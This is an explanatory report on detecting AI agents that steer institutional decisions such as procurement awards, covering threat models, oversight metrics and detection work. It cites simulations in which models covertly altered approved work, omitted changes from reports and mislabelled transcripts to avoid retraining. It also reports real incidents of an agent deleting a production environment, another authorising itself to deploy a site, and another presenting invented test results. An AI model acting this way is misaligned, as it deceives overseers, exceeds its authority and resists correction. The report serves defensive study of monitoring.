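# Early Warning Indicators That an AI Agent Is Steering Institutional Decisions

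## What it means for an AI system to steer an institution's decisions

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as databases, email or purchasing software. Public bodies and companies use agents to sort bids, rank job applicants and choose which businesses to inspect. Often a person still makes the formal decision, such as an official who signs a contract or a manager who hires an applicant. That person is responsible for the decision even if the agent's output settled it. The agent is steering the institution's decisions if its output settles them, the result differs from what the responsible person wants, and that person does not know. Early warning indicators are observable signs that could alert the organisation before much harm has built up.

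### The decision pipeline

Most institutional decisions come at the end of a sequence that runs from intake through shortlisting, scoring, drafting and approval to execution. That sequence is the decision pipeline. The person or body formally responsible for the decision, whose name is on it, is the nominal principal: a contracting officer, a hiring panel, a minister. Agents tend to do the early and middle steps and principals the approval, so the principal usually sees only what has already passed through the agent. An official who reads a memo comparing three bids cannot tell from the memo that seven arrived. (Political scientists call the power to decide which options reach the chooser agenda control.)

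The running example is an invented purchasing office that makes 200 awards a month. An agent collects the bids, scores them against the office's criteria and drafts a memo recommending a winner. An official then signs off. One supplier has long won 20% of the awards, about 40 a month.

### Influence, divergence and unawareness

Influence is how much the outcome changes because of what the AI system recommended or did, compared with the award that officials would have made on the same bids without it. Suppose the supplier's wins rise from 40 a month to 52 after the office installs the agent. That increase does not measure the agent's influence, because the supplier might have won the extra 12 awards anyway by cutting its prices. The agent can also influence awards without changing the total. If it moved ten awards towards the supplier and ten others away from it, the count would stay at 40.

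Divergence is a gap between the outcomes produced and those the nominal principals want. For a single award, let *w* be the winner with the agent in place, *u* the winner the officials would have picked unaided, and *p* the winner they would want if they knew everything in the bids. There is influence when *w* differs from *u*, and divergence when *w* differs from *p*. Suppose the officials would have picked the old supplier out of habit, but would want another bidder if they knew everything in the bids. If the agent's scoring leads them to choose that bidder, *w* differs from *u* but equals *p*, and the agent has improved the decision. If the agent instead recommends the old supplier and they choose it, *w* equals *u* but differs from *p*, so there is divergence that the agent did not cause.

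Unawareness means that the principals do not know of the influence or the divergence, whether or not anyone or anything hid it from them.

Steering requires all three conditions. If an office head decides in writing that officials will sign whatever the agent ranks first on small purchases, and checks that the ranking matches the office's aims, the agent's influence is close to total, but this is ordinary delegation. In another office, a scoring tool gives too much weight to price and deliveries start arriving late. The internal auditor reports the cause, and the office keeps the tool until its contract runs out. The tool moves outcomes away from what the office wants, but everybody knows it. This is bad management, and the remedy is a management decision rather than a detection programme.

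Slow drift is a difficult case. Suppose the long-standing supplier submits tidy, uniform documents that the agent reads without error, while rivals send scanned tables from which it fails to extract some figures. The agent scores the missing figures as zero. The supplier's share rises by half a percentage point a month, but each memo looks reasonable and the officials keep signing. After a year the share is 26%, though nobody chose that outcome. All three parts are present, even though the agent has no plan to favor the supplier.

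The definition leaves out intent because the office loses the same money whether or not the agent intended to steer its decisions, and its award records may look much the same. Intent still matters when choosing indicators, because an agent that conceals its effect would avoid leaving some of the signs that accidental drift leaves.

### The Institutional Compromise threat model

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) described a large-scale version of this problem, which they called Institutional Compromise. *Signals in the Noise*, written at the non-profit Arcadia Impact, draws on a literature review and 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as AI security and open-source investigation. Institutional Compromise begins with an agent that the institution itself installed, and they judged that it required only existing capabilities. They contrasted it with an agent that escapes its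 developer and gathers computing power and money, which in June 2026 they thought existing systems could not yet fully do. They gave Institutional Compromise priority for near-term spending on detection.

In one scenario, a defence ministry buys an autonomous logistics system and gives it access to inventory databases, procurement, transport networks and budget tools. The ministry deploys it in a hurry, with little adversarial testing. The system pursues its efficiency metrics hard, rerouting supplies according to its own threat assessments and making purchases that depart from what the command intended. When officers question it, it gives justifications that satisfy them and obscure how much it is deciding alone. Over six months the supply chain comes to depend on its choices, so overriding it would disrupt operations. The ministry discovers the weakness during fighting, when forward positions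 run short of supplies.

The system need not be hostile to cause harm. In this example, it is trying to succeed at the task it was given, and the harm comes from the difference between the metric and the ministry's interests.

Ordinary intrusion detection would find nothing here, because security teams look for signs such as a stolen password, a connection to an unfamiliar server, or a program running where it has no permission to run. Bollinger and colleagues tried to apply the Diamond Model, a standard scheme that describes an attack by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim, and reported that the case did not fit in several ways. The institution had authorised all of the access, so nobody had broken in. The decline might never produce an incident to investigate, and the victim was also the operator. The purchasing office is in the same position, because every database query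 and draft memo comes from an account that the office created for the purpose.

The remaining question is whether the agent's behaviour still serves the institution, which the paper calls "a judgement call, not a technical finding". That seems right about setting the standard but too pessimistic about measuring against it. Only people can decide what the office wants from its suppliers, and different officials may want different things. Once they have written down the criteria, though, much can be counted, including which suppliers win and how often an official changes a recommendation. The paper's own list of signs includes procurement concentrating on fewer suppliers, budgets departing from stated strategy, and contract changes that gradually widen the system's scope. It rates such records as highly feasible to monitor and of medium value for detection.

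Outside observers seem less likely to detect steering than people inside the institution. Public records may reveal the downstream effects, but the most important comparison, between what the system recommended and what the institution intended, requires internal data.

### Anthropic's government-decisions pathway

AI developers have raised a related concern about their own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists eight pathways by which a model's own actions could contribute to catastrophe in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). The last is "decision sabotage within major governments", in which a model that can shape much of the information reaching important decision-makers uses this opportunity to influence government action, either to extend its own reach or to serve its own idiosyncratic interests. Anthropic thought the model would have to choose strategically what to show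 officials and their advisers across many interactions, without any one choice being obvious enough to raise concern. Setting aside the use of models inside AI developers, it believed governments accounted for a large majority of the remaining risk.

Anthropic nevertheless rated the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". For governments, it gave three reasons, which it graded strong, moderate and weak. The strong reason was that it had found no consistent goals in its model that would lead to such behaviour, and a campaign of this kind needs consistency because it must work in many contexts. The evidence that this finding extends to government settings was more limited, coming from "a few very lightweight assessments". The moderate reason was that governments adopt new technology cautiously. The weak reason was monitoring, because Anthropic can observe much less of what happens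 at a customer than on its own systems. It still expected operators to have a fairly good chance of noticing such behaviour, either from the model's visible reasoning or from "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations".

That expectation relies on the customer to notice the problem. An official has to read closely to spot a clumsy recommendation, and the drifting purchasing office has none to spot. The February assessment also assumed that no major government relied on a Claude model heavily enough for it to sway high-stakes decisions. Anthropic said that credible evidence of such reliance on any system built on a large language model, in a government where Claude is deployed, would be a reason to doubt the assessment's conclusion.

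The ratings have since changed. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview put the risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The update left out pathways that depend on outside use because the company had not released the model generally. The August risk report raised the rating to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The company kept the rating at "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.

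So the increase is not evidence that models have begun to steer governments. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside use than from the company's internal use. The incidents bear on steering less directly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, the blogger thezvi objected to the report's confidence in monitoring, citing an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. A purchasing office with no AI specialists is unlikely to do better at noticing such problems by chance.

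The August rating has received little outside scrutiny. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from AI systems, but they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

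Steering as defined above is also broader than the danger Anthropic assesses. The April update covers actions that are self-evidently undesirable, whether or not the model intends the resulting risk, and excludes "honest mistakes". An agent that misreads scanned tables has made an honest mistake, but it could still lead the office to buy from the wrong supplier, even if the developer is right that the model has no hidden goals.

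METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. The purchasing agent runs with human knowledge and permission, so a finding about rogue deployments doesn't show whether it is steering awards.

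### What evidence exists

Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they could not validate their frameworks against real incidents of AI systems escaping human control, because nobody had confirmed any. They did find behaviour that might lead to such an incident. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had collected more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with chatbots and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, including cases where systems ignored instructions or deceived their users. Deployed models therefore sometimes do such things, but nobody can tell from a chat transcript whether an institution's decisions changed. Bollinger and colleagues also cite a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was told to fix a routine bug in December 2025 and instead deleted and rebuilt the production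 environment, which took the service down for 13 hours. A gradual shift in contract awards would be much harder to notice than an outage.

Simulations come closer to showing an agent steering decisions. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested frontier models as autonomous agents in high-stakes experimental scenarios, and their case studies include agents that covertly changed code and agents that mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. The mislabelling resembles steering from the middle of a pipeline, because the agent alters the information that someone else uses to make the formal decision. Such experiments can show that this behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in a working office. Much of the remaining evidence comes from risk scores, ranking software and other decision systems that officials were using long before there were AI agents.

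The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence either way. By definition, an institution that an agent is steering is unaware of it, so the institution has nothing to report until it finds out.

### Indicators and indications

Intelligence analysts who try to warn of attacks distinguish indicators from indications. An indicator is a possible event that analysts list in advance as a sign of an attack, such as troops moving fuel to a border. An indication is such a sign that somebody has actually observed. In this report, an indicator must also be more likely if an AI agent is steering decisions than if it is not. A memo's confident tone does not qualify, because a sound agent writes confident memos too.

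The purchasing office might choose as an indicator that the long-standing supplier's share rises well above 20% without its bids becoming cheaper or better. If the supplier then wins 52 of 200 awards in March on unchanged terms, the office has an indication but not yet a finding. A rival may have closed, or the office may have bought more of the goods this supplier sells. For this reason, bodies that issue warnings often use graded levels and raise the level as indications accumulate.

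Writing the list beforehand makes it easier to test explanations later. After a suspicious month, almost any feature of the records can look like evidence, and an official who has signed 52 memos will have an innocent explanation ready. If the office has already recorded what an innocent rise would look like (lower prices, fewer rival bidders, or a change in what it buys), it can check the official's explanation against the original bids.

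## How an agent can move a decision that a person signs

To draw up such a list in advance, the purchasing office has to know where in the decision process its agent could change an award.

| Step | What the official sees | What the official cannot see | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A file of bids that looks complete | A bid that the agent never filed | Receipts in the mail server or bid portal |
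| Shortlisting | Three eligible bids | The seven that the agent ruled out, and why | A list of exclusions, if the office requires one |
| Scoring | A ranking with totals | The totals that a correct or independent scoring would give | Component scores and the original bids |
| Drafting | A memo with a clear recommendation | Caveats that the memo leaves out | Earlier drafts and working notes |
| Order and timing | One memo and a deadline | How long the case was ready, and what else is waiting | Timestamps in the workflow system |
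| Execution | Confirmation that the order went out | Terms that differ from those approved | The supplier's copy, invoices and payments |

### From the inbox to the purchase order

Intake and shortlisting can both remove options, but they leave different evidence. If the agent files an emailed bid as general correspondence, the bidder still has proof of sending it, and anyone can compare the bids on the mail server with those in the file. If the agent rules out a bid at shortlisting, perhaps because it overlooked a certificate on the last page, the bid is still in the file, but the reason may exist only in the agent's working notes. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation RAND, says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that the options the AI excludes are "just not there anymore". The people choosing therefore don't know to ask about them.

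An agent that scores bids can change the winner with a very small adjustment. Suppose the office gives price 60% of the marks and quality 40%. Bidder A gets 80 for price and 60 for quality, a total of 72. Bidder B gets 65 and 80, a total of 71. If the agent applies weights of 55% and 45% instead, B wins by 71.75 to 71, and an auditor with the component scores can catch the error in a spreadsheet. If the agent keeps the right weights but gives B 83 for quality, B wins by 72.2 to 72 and the arithmetic is correct. To find the problem, somebody has to read the bid and score it again, and two careful people might easily differ by three marks. One award therefore proves little, but three extra marks for the same bidder over a hundred awards would be much harder to explain.

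Caveats can disappear as a finding is passed up to the person who makes the decision, even if everyone involved is competent. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this qualification attrition. In Hill's example, the original finding is that one option performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available, with moderate confidence. After a few rounds of summarising, it becomes "analysis identifies Option A as optimal". A one-page memo can keep the conditions, and they can still be buried in a forty-page report. Hill suggests tracing successive versions and recording whether assumptions, uncertainty, sources and dissent survive in each one.

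The article offers a theory but no measurements, and Hill accepts that the process is older than AI. So a missing caveat alone is not an indicator. To treat it as one, the office would need to know how often its own staff's memos dropped caveats before the agent arrived, or find that caveats are missing more often when one particular supplier wins.

An agent can influence a decision through the order and timing of documents, without changing a word in them. If it delivers a renewal memo three days before a contract expires, the official can't refuse without leaving the office without supplies. With thirty days left, the official could have asked for new bids. A backlog would also make memos late, but the timestamps would show whether some suppliers' renewals are late more often than others'.

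After an official signs, the agent may issue the purchase order. An official who approved 500 units may not open the contract and so may miss an automatic renewal clause. The supplier and the finance department hold their own copies, so execution, like intake, is comparatively easy to check. But most of the evidence about shortlisting, scoring and drafting is in records the agent writes, and the office may have to decide to keep those records before it has any reason to want them.

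### A formal model of who decides

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes three metrics for this kind of shift, based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective choice. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, whatever everyone else does. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. The metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems.

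They also distinguish three ways people lose power. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold decision-making roles. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. The third is AI agenda control, as when the purchasing agent draws up the shortlist.

Suppose the purchasing office sends large contracts to a panel of three officials, Ada, Ben and Cara, who vote by majority. Any two of them can choose the supplier, so each pair is a minimal decisive coalition.

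Ada then starts voting for whatever the agent recommends. The panel's rules have not changed, but in effect the agent now has her vote. The minimal coalitions are the agent with Ben, the agent with Cara, and Ben with Cara. Each coalition still has two members, so the change shows only in who those members are. Once Ben also votes as the agent recommends, the agent controls two of the three votes. It is decisive alone, and Cara's vote can no longer affect any award. In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the formal end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. The panel has reached that state, although three people still vote and sign.

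The size of the minimal coalition can be misleading on its own. If the office had abolished two seats and left Ada to decide unaided, the coalition would also have shrunk to one member, but that member would be a person.

Now suppose all three officials vote independently again, but the agent cuts ten bidders to three before the panel meets. Even a unanimous panel cannot choose any of the seven excluded bidders. A bidder can win only if the agent shortlists it and two officials vote for it, so every minimal coalition consists of the agent and two officials. The agent has gained a veto over every bidder, even though larger coalitions, with three members instead of two, might look like wider participation.

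If the agent can predict how the panel will vote, it can do more than veto bidders. Suppose the three officials would all rank the ten bidders in the same order. An agent that shortlists their eighth, ninth and tenth choices ensures that the eighth wins. By choosing which three to shortlist, it can make any bidder win except the bottom two. The panel still votes freely, and it never overrides a recommendation because it never receives one.

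These coalitions would be hard to count in a real office. The count depends on whether Ada follows the agent, which someone has to infer from her behaviour. If she agrees with it every time, she may be deferring to it, or she may be reading the bids and reaching the same view. Always following the agent is also a demanding condition. If Ada and Ben each follow it in 90% of cases, independently of each other, it has both votes in 81% of cases, and the rest may include the contracts that matter most. The coalitions also stay the same if the agent drops a caveat or changes the terms after the vote.

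The metrics measure the agent's power over outcomes, which is close to influence. They do not depend on whether the agent picks the suppliers that the office wants, or whether the office head approved the arrangement, so the office needs other evidence for divergence and unawareness.

RAND's concern about irreversibility applies more to a whole society than to one office. Boudreaux told RAND that people might fail to recover control because the AI systems would have to give it back, because people would have lost the necessary skills, and because removing the systems would be costly and complex. In one office, a purchasing manager can switch the agent off. The loss of skills is a more realistic worry there, since after two years nobody may be able to compare ten bids by hand. Boudreaux suggested tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and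 how far the AI's authority extends. In June he and his colleagues were developing "agency audits" to assess how new models would affect human decision-making.

### Agents that altered work in simulations

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed 12 models in a fictional AI company, each as the research agent on a project. The agent had objected to an experiment, and the project lead had overruled it. Each model ran through the scenario 20 times, and another model classified the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly altered the work in 11 runs while presenting it as legitimate. Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models did not do so in any run.

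In one Gemini run, the agent reported that the job had completed successfully and omitted its own change. It disclosed the change only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved material and whether the summary had left out any local changes. This combines the execution and drafting routes. Without those questions, the lead would have relied on work that differed from what she had approved, after reading in a memo that nothing was wrong.

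Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but it told the team, so this was not steering.

Lynch and colleagues warn against reading the counts as failure rates for ordinary use. They were looking for failures, and they refined this scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models might fail in versions that nobody tried. The samples are also so small that a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16% in this scenario, at the usual 95% level. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It covertly altered the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there are too few runs to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

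Another of their experiments is closer to scoring bids. Models read 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and labelled each one as compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always non-compliant. In one version, the prompt stated that the developer would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to train future models not to refuse in this way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the prompt attached that consequence to the compliant label instead, the error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both versions, so the stated consequences were affecting the models' answers.

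A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, but it returned no valid label in 75.6% of calls. Under the original definition, an explicit option to decline reduced errors, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer errors in the basic version, at 11.1% and 1.1%. However, the transcripts concerned mass surveillance and distress in AI systems, which Claude models often treat as morally important, and the researchers did not search equally for subjects that might sway other developers' models.

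A purchasing agent may also be told the consequences of its scores, for example that a supplier with fewer than 60 marks loses its contract. The experiment doesn't show that a model would change a score to protect a supplier, but it suggests that an office should leave such consequences out of the scoring instructions where it can. Removing the sentence about training cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 27.8%, though the prompt still described a training pipeline.

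An agent can also mislead the signer on behalf of someone else. In a simulated fraud, a company founder asked the agent to tidy files that contained evidence against him. DeepSeek V4 created or changed records in ways that could hide the evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Sonnet 4.6 in none. Such files would mislead an official who later relied on them whether or not someone had prompted the agent, so an altered record does not by itself show who was responsible.

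### Incidents that users reported

Evidence from real use is broader but much rougher. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's Loss of Control Observatory identified its 698 incidents. The Observatory collected 3.39 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or surprise, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420, the figure usually given as the number of transcripts. A stronger model then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. 895 posts scored at least 5, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents. Nearly three-quarters of these scored 5, only one scored 8 and none scored 9.

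A few cases resemble steps in the purchasing pipeline. One agent reportedly recommended a system design that would keep it as the central coordinator, then called this a "control bias" rather than a technical necessity when the user challenged it. Another wrote a message authorising itself to deploy a website, then attributed the message to the user. A third presented invented test results for a trading strategy as real.

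The sample cannot show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many interactions went without incident. Some screenshots may be fake, and some apparent scheming may be ordinary malfunction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also point out that X attracts technology professionals and that many people cannot share transcripts from work because they are confidential. The sample therefore probably excludes most purchasing officials. A more basic problem is that the collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it would miss any steering that went undetected.

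The trend is also hard to interpret. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 between October 2025 and March 2026, while the posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. More capable agents, wider use or a greater readiness to report could each explain part of the difference. The Observatory recorded over 300 incidents in July, nearly double June's figure, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a machine-written news summary. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gave a total of more than 1,600 for the year so far. July's count is close to the figure for the month to 12 March, so unless the method has changed, incidents have not risen steadily.

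### Persuading an official and choosing the official's options

An agent might also try to change officials' minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion on 3,160 American voters who had already used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view. The covert campaign moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

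The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When the topic did come up, the relevant text had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose usual conversations offered more openings received over twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not clearly shift more.

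A purchasing agent does not have this difficulty, because every award passes through it, and it can change the outcome without changing anyone's opinion. If it shortlists three of ten bids, a panel that prefers the cheapest adequate bid will choose the cheapest adequate one of the three. The contract could go to a different supplier than it would have from the full list, yet officials surveyed afterward would report the same views as before. The experiment found that covert persuasion had a small effect, but nobody in it chose from a shortlist, so it is not evidence that the effect of shortlists is either small or large.

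The results are more relevant to officials who discuss a recommendation with the agent, since asking it to defend its choice at length is more like the open conversation. But 21 points is probably too high an estimate for an experienced buyer. Someone who has bought the same goods for ten years usually has firm opinions about the suppliers, unlike the many voters who have no settled view on basic income.

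Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by auditing the responses. An auditor could also examine a memo for slanted text. But a shortlist of three sound bids may contain no slanted text, and the auditor would have to find the seven bids left out to see what was wrong.

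## How the people who approve decisions behave

An auditor who cannot tell whether a shortlist is sound can still find out how closely an official reviewed it. Workflow software usually records who opened a memo and when, what they changed, and when they signed.

### The override rate

The override rate is the share of the agent's recommendations that human reviewers reject or change. To compute it, the purchasing office counts the cases where the signed award differs from the agent's recommendation and divides by the number of recommendations. It should also count recommendations that an official sent back for another attempt. Otherwise, if the agent then names a new winner and the official approves it, the office can log the case as an acceptance even though the official rejected the first recommendation.

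Suppose the agent is right in 95% of the office's 200 monthly cases, and the officials catch 80% of its errors. The agent makes 10 errors and the officials override 8 of them, an override rate of 4%. The rate would be zero if the officials signed everything without reading it, letting all 10 wrong awards go out, but it would also be zero if the agent made no errors and the officials studied every bid.

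An override rate of 4% is just as ambiguous. If the agent makes 40 errors a month and the officials catch a fifth of them, they also override 8 recommendations, but 32 wrong awards go out instead of 2. Officials who rejected 4% of memos at random, perhaps to look diligent, would also average 8 overrides a month, but they would catch a real error only about once every two or three months.

The office therefore needs to know the agent's error rate, which it can estimate by placing made-up cases with known answers among the real ones. If the agent errs in 5% of cases, careful officials would go a month without an override only about once in 3,500 months, but if it errs in 0.5% of cases, they would do so in 45% of months.

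A falling override rate is also hard to interpret. If overrides drop from eight a month to two, the agent may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking. A sudden drop after a software update suggests that the agent improved. A slow decline while the software stays the same is more likely to mean that the officials are checking less, though suppliers may also have started sending clearer bids.

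### Ability and reluctance

A reviewer can approve a flawed recommendation because she can't tell it from a sound one, or because she has doubts but wants more evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint or rare signals, measures these two causes separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to human oversight of AI systems. In its framework, overseers gather cues that something is wrong until they have enough to justify stepping in.

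The theory also covers mistaken overrides, which the arithmetic above left out. Suppose an official catches 80% of the agent's errors and wrongly rejects 2% of its sound recommendations. In a month with 10 errors, she overrides 8 bad recommendations and about 4 good ones. Her manager then asks for a written defence of every override. She can still spot errors as well as before, but now objects only when she is more certain. If her wrongful rejections fall to 0.2%, she catches only about half the errors under the standard model, which treats the evidence in good and bad cases as two bell curves of equal width. Her overrides fall from about 12 a month to 5 or 6, and her manager may conclude that the agent has improved.

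Gaube and colleagues write that monitoring works only if overseers have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Each condition can fail in the purchasing office. The agent may never have filed a bid, the official may overlook a certificate in a bid it did file, or she may interpret three extra marks for quality as an ordinary difference of opinion.

People also tend to accept automated advice with too little checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Gaube and colleagues point to people's limited attention during long periods of passive monitoring, and to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. They add that an overseer may still not understand an AI system after reading its explanations. Their paper draws on earlier research and does not measure how often reviewers fail.

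### An experiment with biased hiring advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured how far people follow biased recommendations. They asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth candidate's CV was written for a different job. Anyone who did not pick him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could see which group got more interviews.

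Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order. The researchers simulated the AI system and set the moderate bias to match the average preferences of three real language models in a CV-ranking test. They also reversed this bias for some participants.

For well-paid jobs, participants without advice favoured the white candidates about 49% of the time. When moderately biased advice favoured white candidates in 74% of cases, participants favoured them in 75%. When the advice was biased the other way and favoured white candidates in 26% of cases, participants favoured them in 25%. Severely biased advice always favoured the same group, and participants followed it about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs and about 85% for low-paid ones.

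This is evidence of influence because the researchers could compare choices made with biased advice against choices made without it. Judged by override rate alone, the participants would have looked like independent reviewers. They went against the severely biased advice about 10% of the time for the well-paid jobs, more than twice the 4% that careful officials would produce in the purchasing office. Yet the advice had moved their choices from an even split to nine in ten matching its recommendations.

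Asking reviewers whether they rely on the AI would not have worked much better. Participants who called the advice poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the advice severely favoured the other group. That figure comes from an exploratory analysis, but it is a reason to be wary when officials say in a staff survey that they ignore the agent.

The researchers excluded 345 of 2,300 trials (15%) because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate. The AI never recommended that candidate, so these mistakes were the participants' own. An override by an inattentive reviewer can make a decision worse.

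The participants were online volunteers who earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and none of them had to work with the person they chose. An experienced buyer who knows the suppliers may resist bad advice more often. The University of Washington (2025), where most of the team worked, quoted the senior author, Aylin Caliskan, as saying real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get. It also reported that bias dropped 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations, but none of the individual comparisons behind that result in the paper was statistically significant. An office therefore has little reason to rely on such a test to protect its decisions.

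### Other measures from the workflow log

An office can compute several other measures from records it probably keeps already.

| Measure | How to compute it | Innocent reason for a worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Time of signing minus time of opening the memo | The official read the bids earlier or on paper |
| Editing | Words changed between the agent's draft and the signed memo, as a share of the draft | The draft was good |
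| Files opened | Share of cases where the official opened an original bid before signing | A colleague had already checked the bids |
| Differences between reviewers | Each official's override rate, on cases assigned at random | The criteria leave little room for judgement |
| Extra work to reject | Required fields, clicks and approvals for rejecting, minus those for accepting | Engineers need the reasons to correct the agent |

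The office should track the share of memos that officials sign faster than anyone could read them. A 600-word memo takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so an official who opens it and signs after 20 seconds has not read it in that sitting. Average review time can hide these fast approvals, because a few memos left open for 40 minutes can raise the average whether or not anyone was reading them.

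Editing scores can also mislead. An official who fixes the commas in every memo will score higher than one who changes only the supplier's name. The office can avoid this by counting changes to the winner, the price and the contract terms separately. For file access, it matters which bids the official opened. An official who reads only the recommended bid can tell whether it is adequate, but she has to open the losing bids to find out whether one of them was better.

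Comparisons between officials need several months of data. If four officials each handle 50 cases a month and the true override rate is 4%, each should average two overrides a month. By chance, an official would still have none in about 13% of months. Over six months, each should have about twelve, and chance would very rarely produce none.

If officials used to disagree about bids and now rarely do, they may all be deferring to the agent. They may also be working from better information, since the agent's memo gives everyone the same complete comparison. Their agreement is more worrying if they still disagree when they judge the same bids without the memo.

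### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

People were quickly approving automated decisions before AI agents existed. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for that condition. When a claim did not match the list, the system sent it to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

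Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to process fifty claims.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not stop anyone from receiving care. Two Cigna health plan members then sued in California, alleging that the company had failed to review claims fairly and thoroughly. The Hospitalist reported that Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

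If ProPublica's account is right, the software almost entirely determined these denials. But the review times do not show how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

Steering also requires the institution to be unaware of what is happening, and Cigna was aware. Executives had designed the process, and a former official said the legal department had approved it. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared cases. The same review times in the purchasing office would be more alarming if the office head believed that officials were reading the bids.

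### When rejecting takes more work

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies rules to immigration records and recommends which case an official should consider next, and for what action. The official then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials for IPIC through freedom-of-information requests. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that IPIC's design pushes officials towards accepting its recommendations. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group says heavy caseloads give officials good reason to take the easier option.

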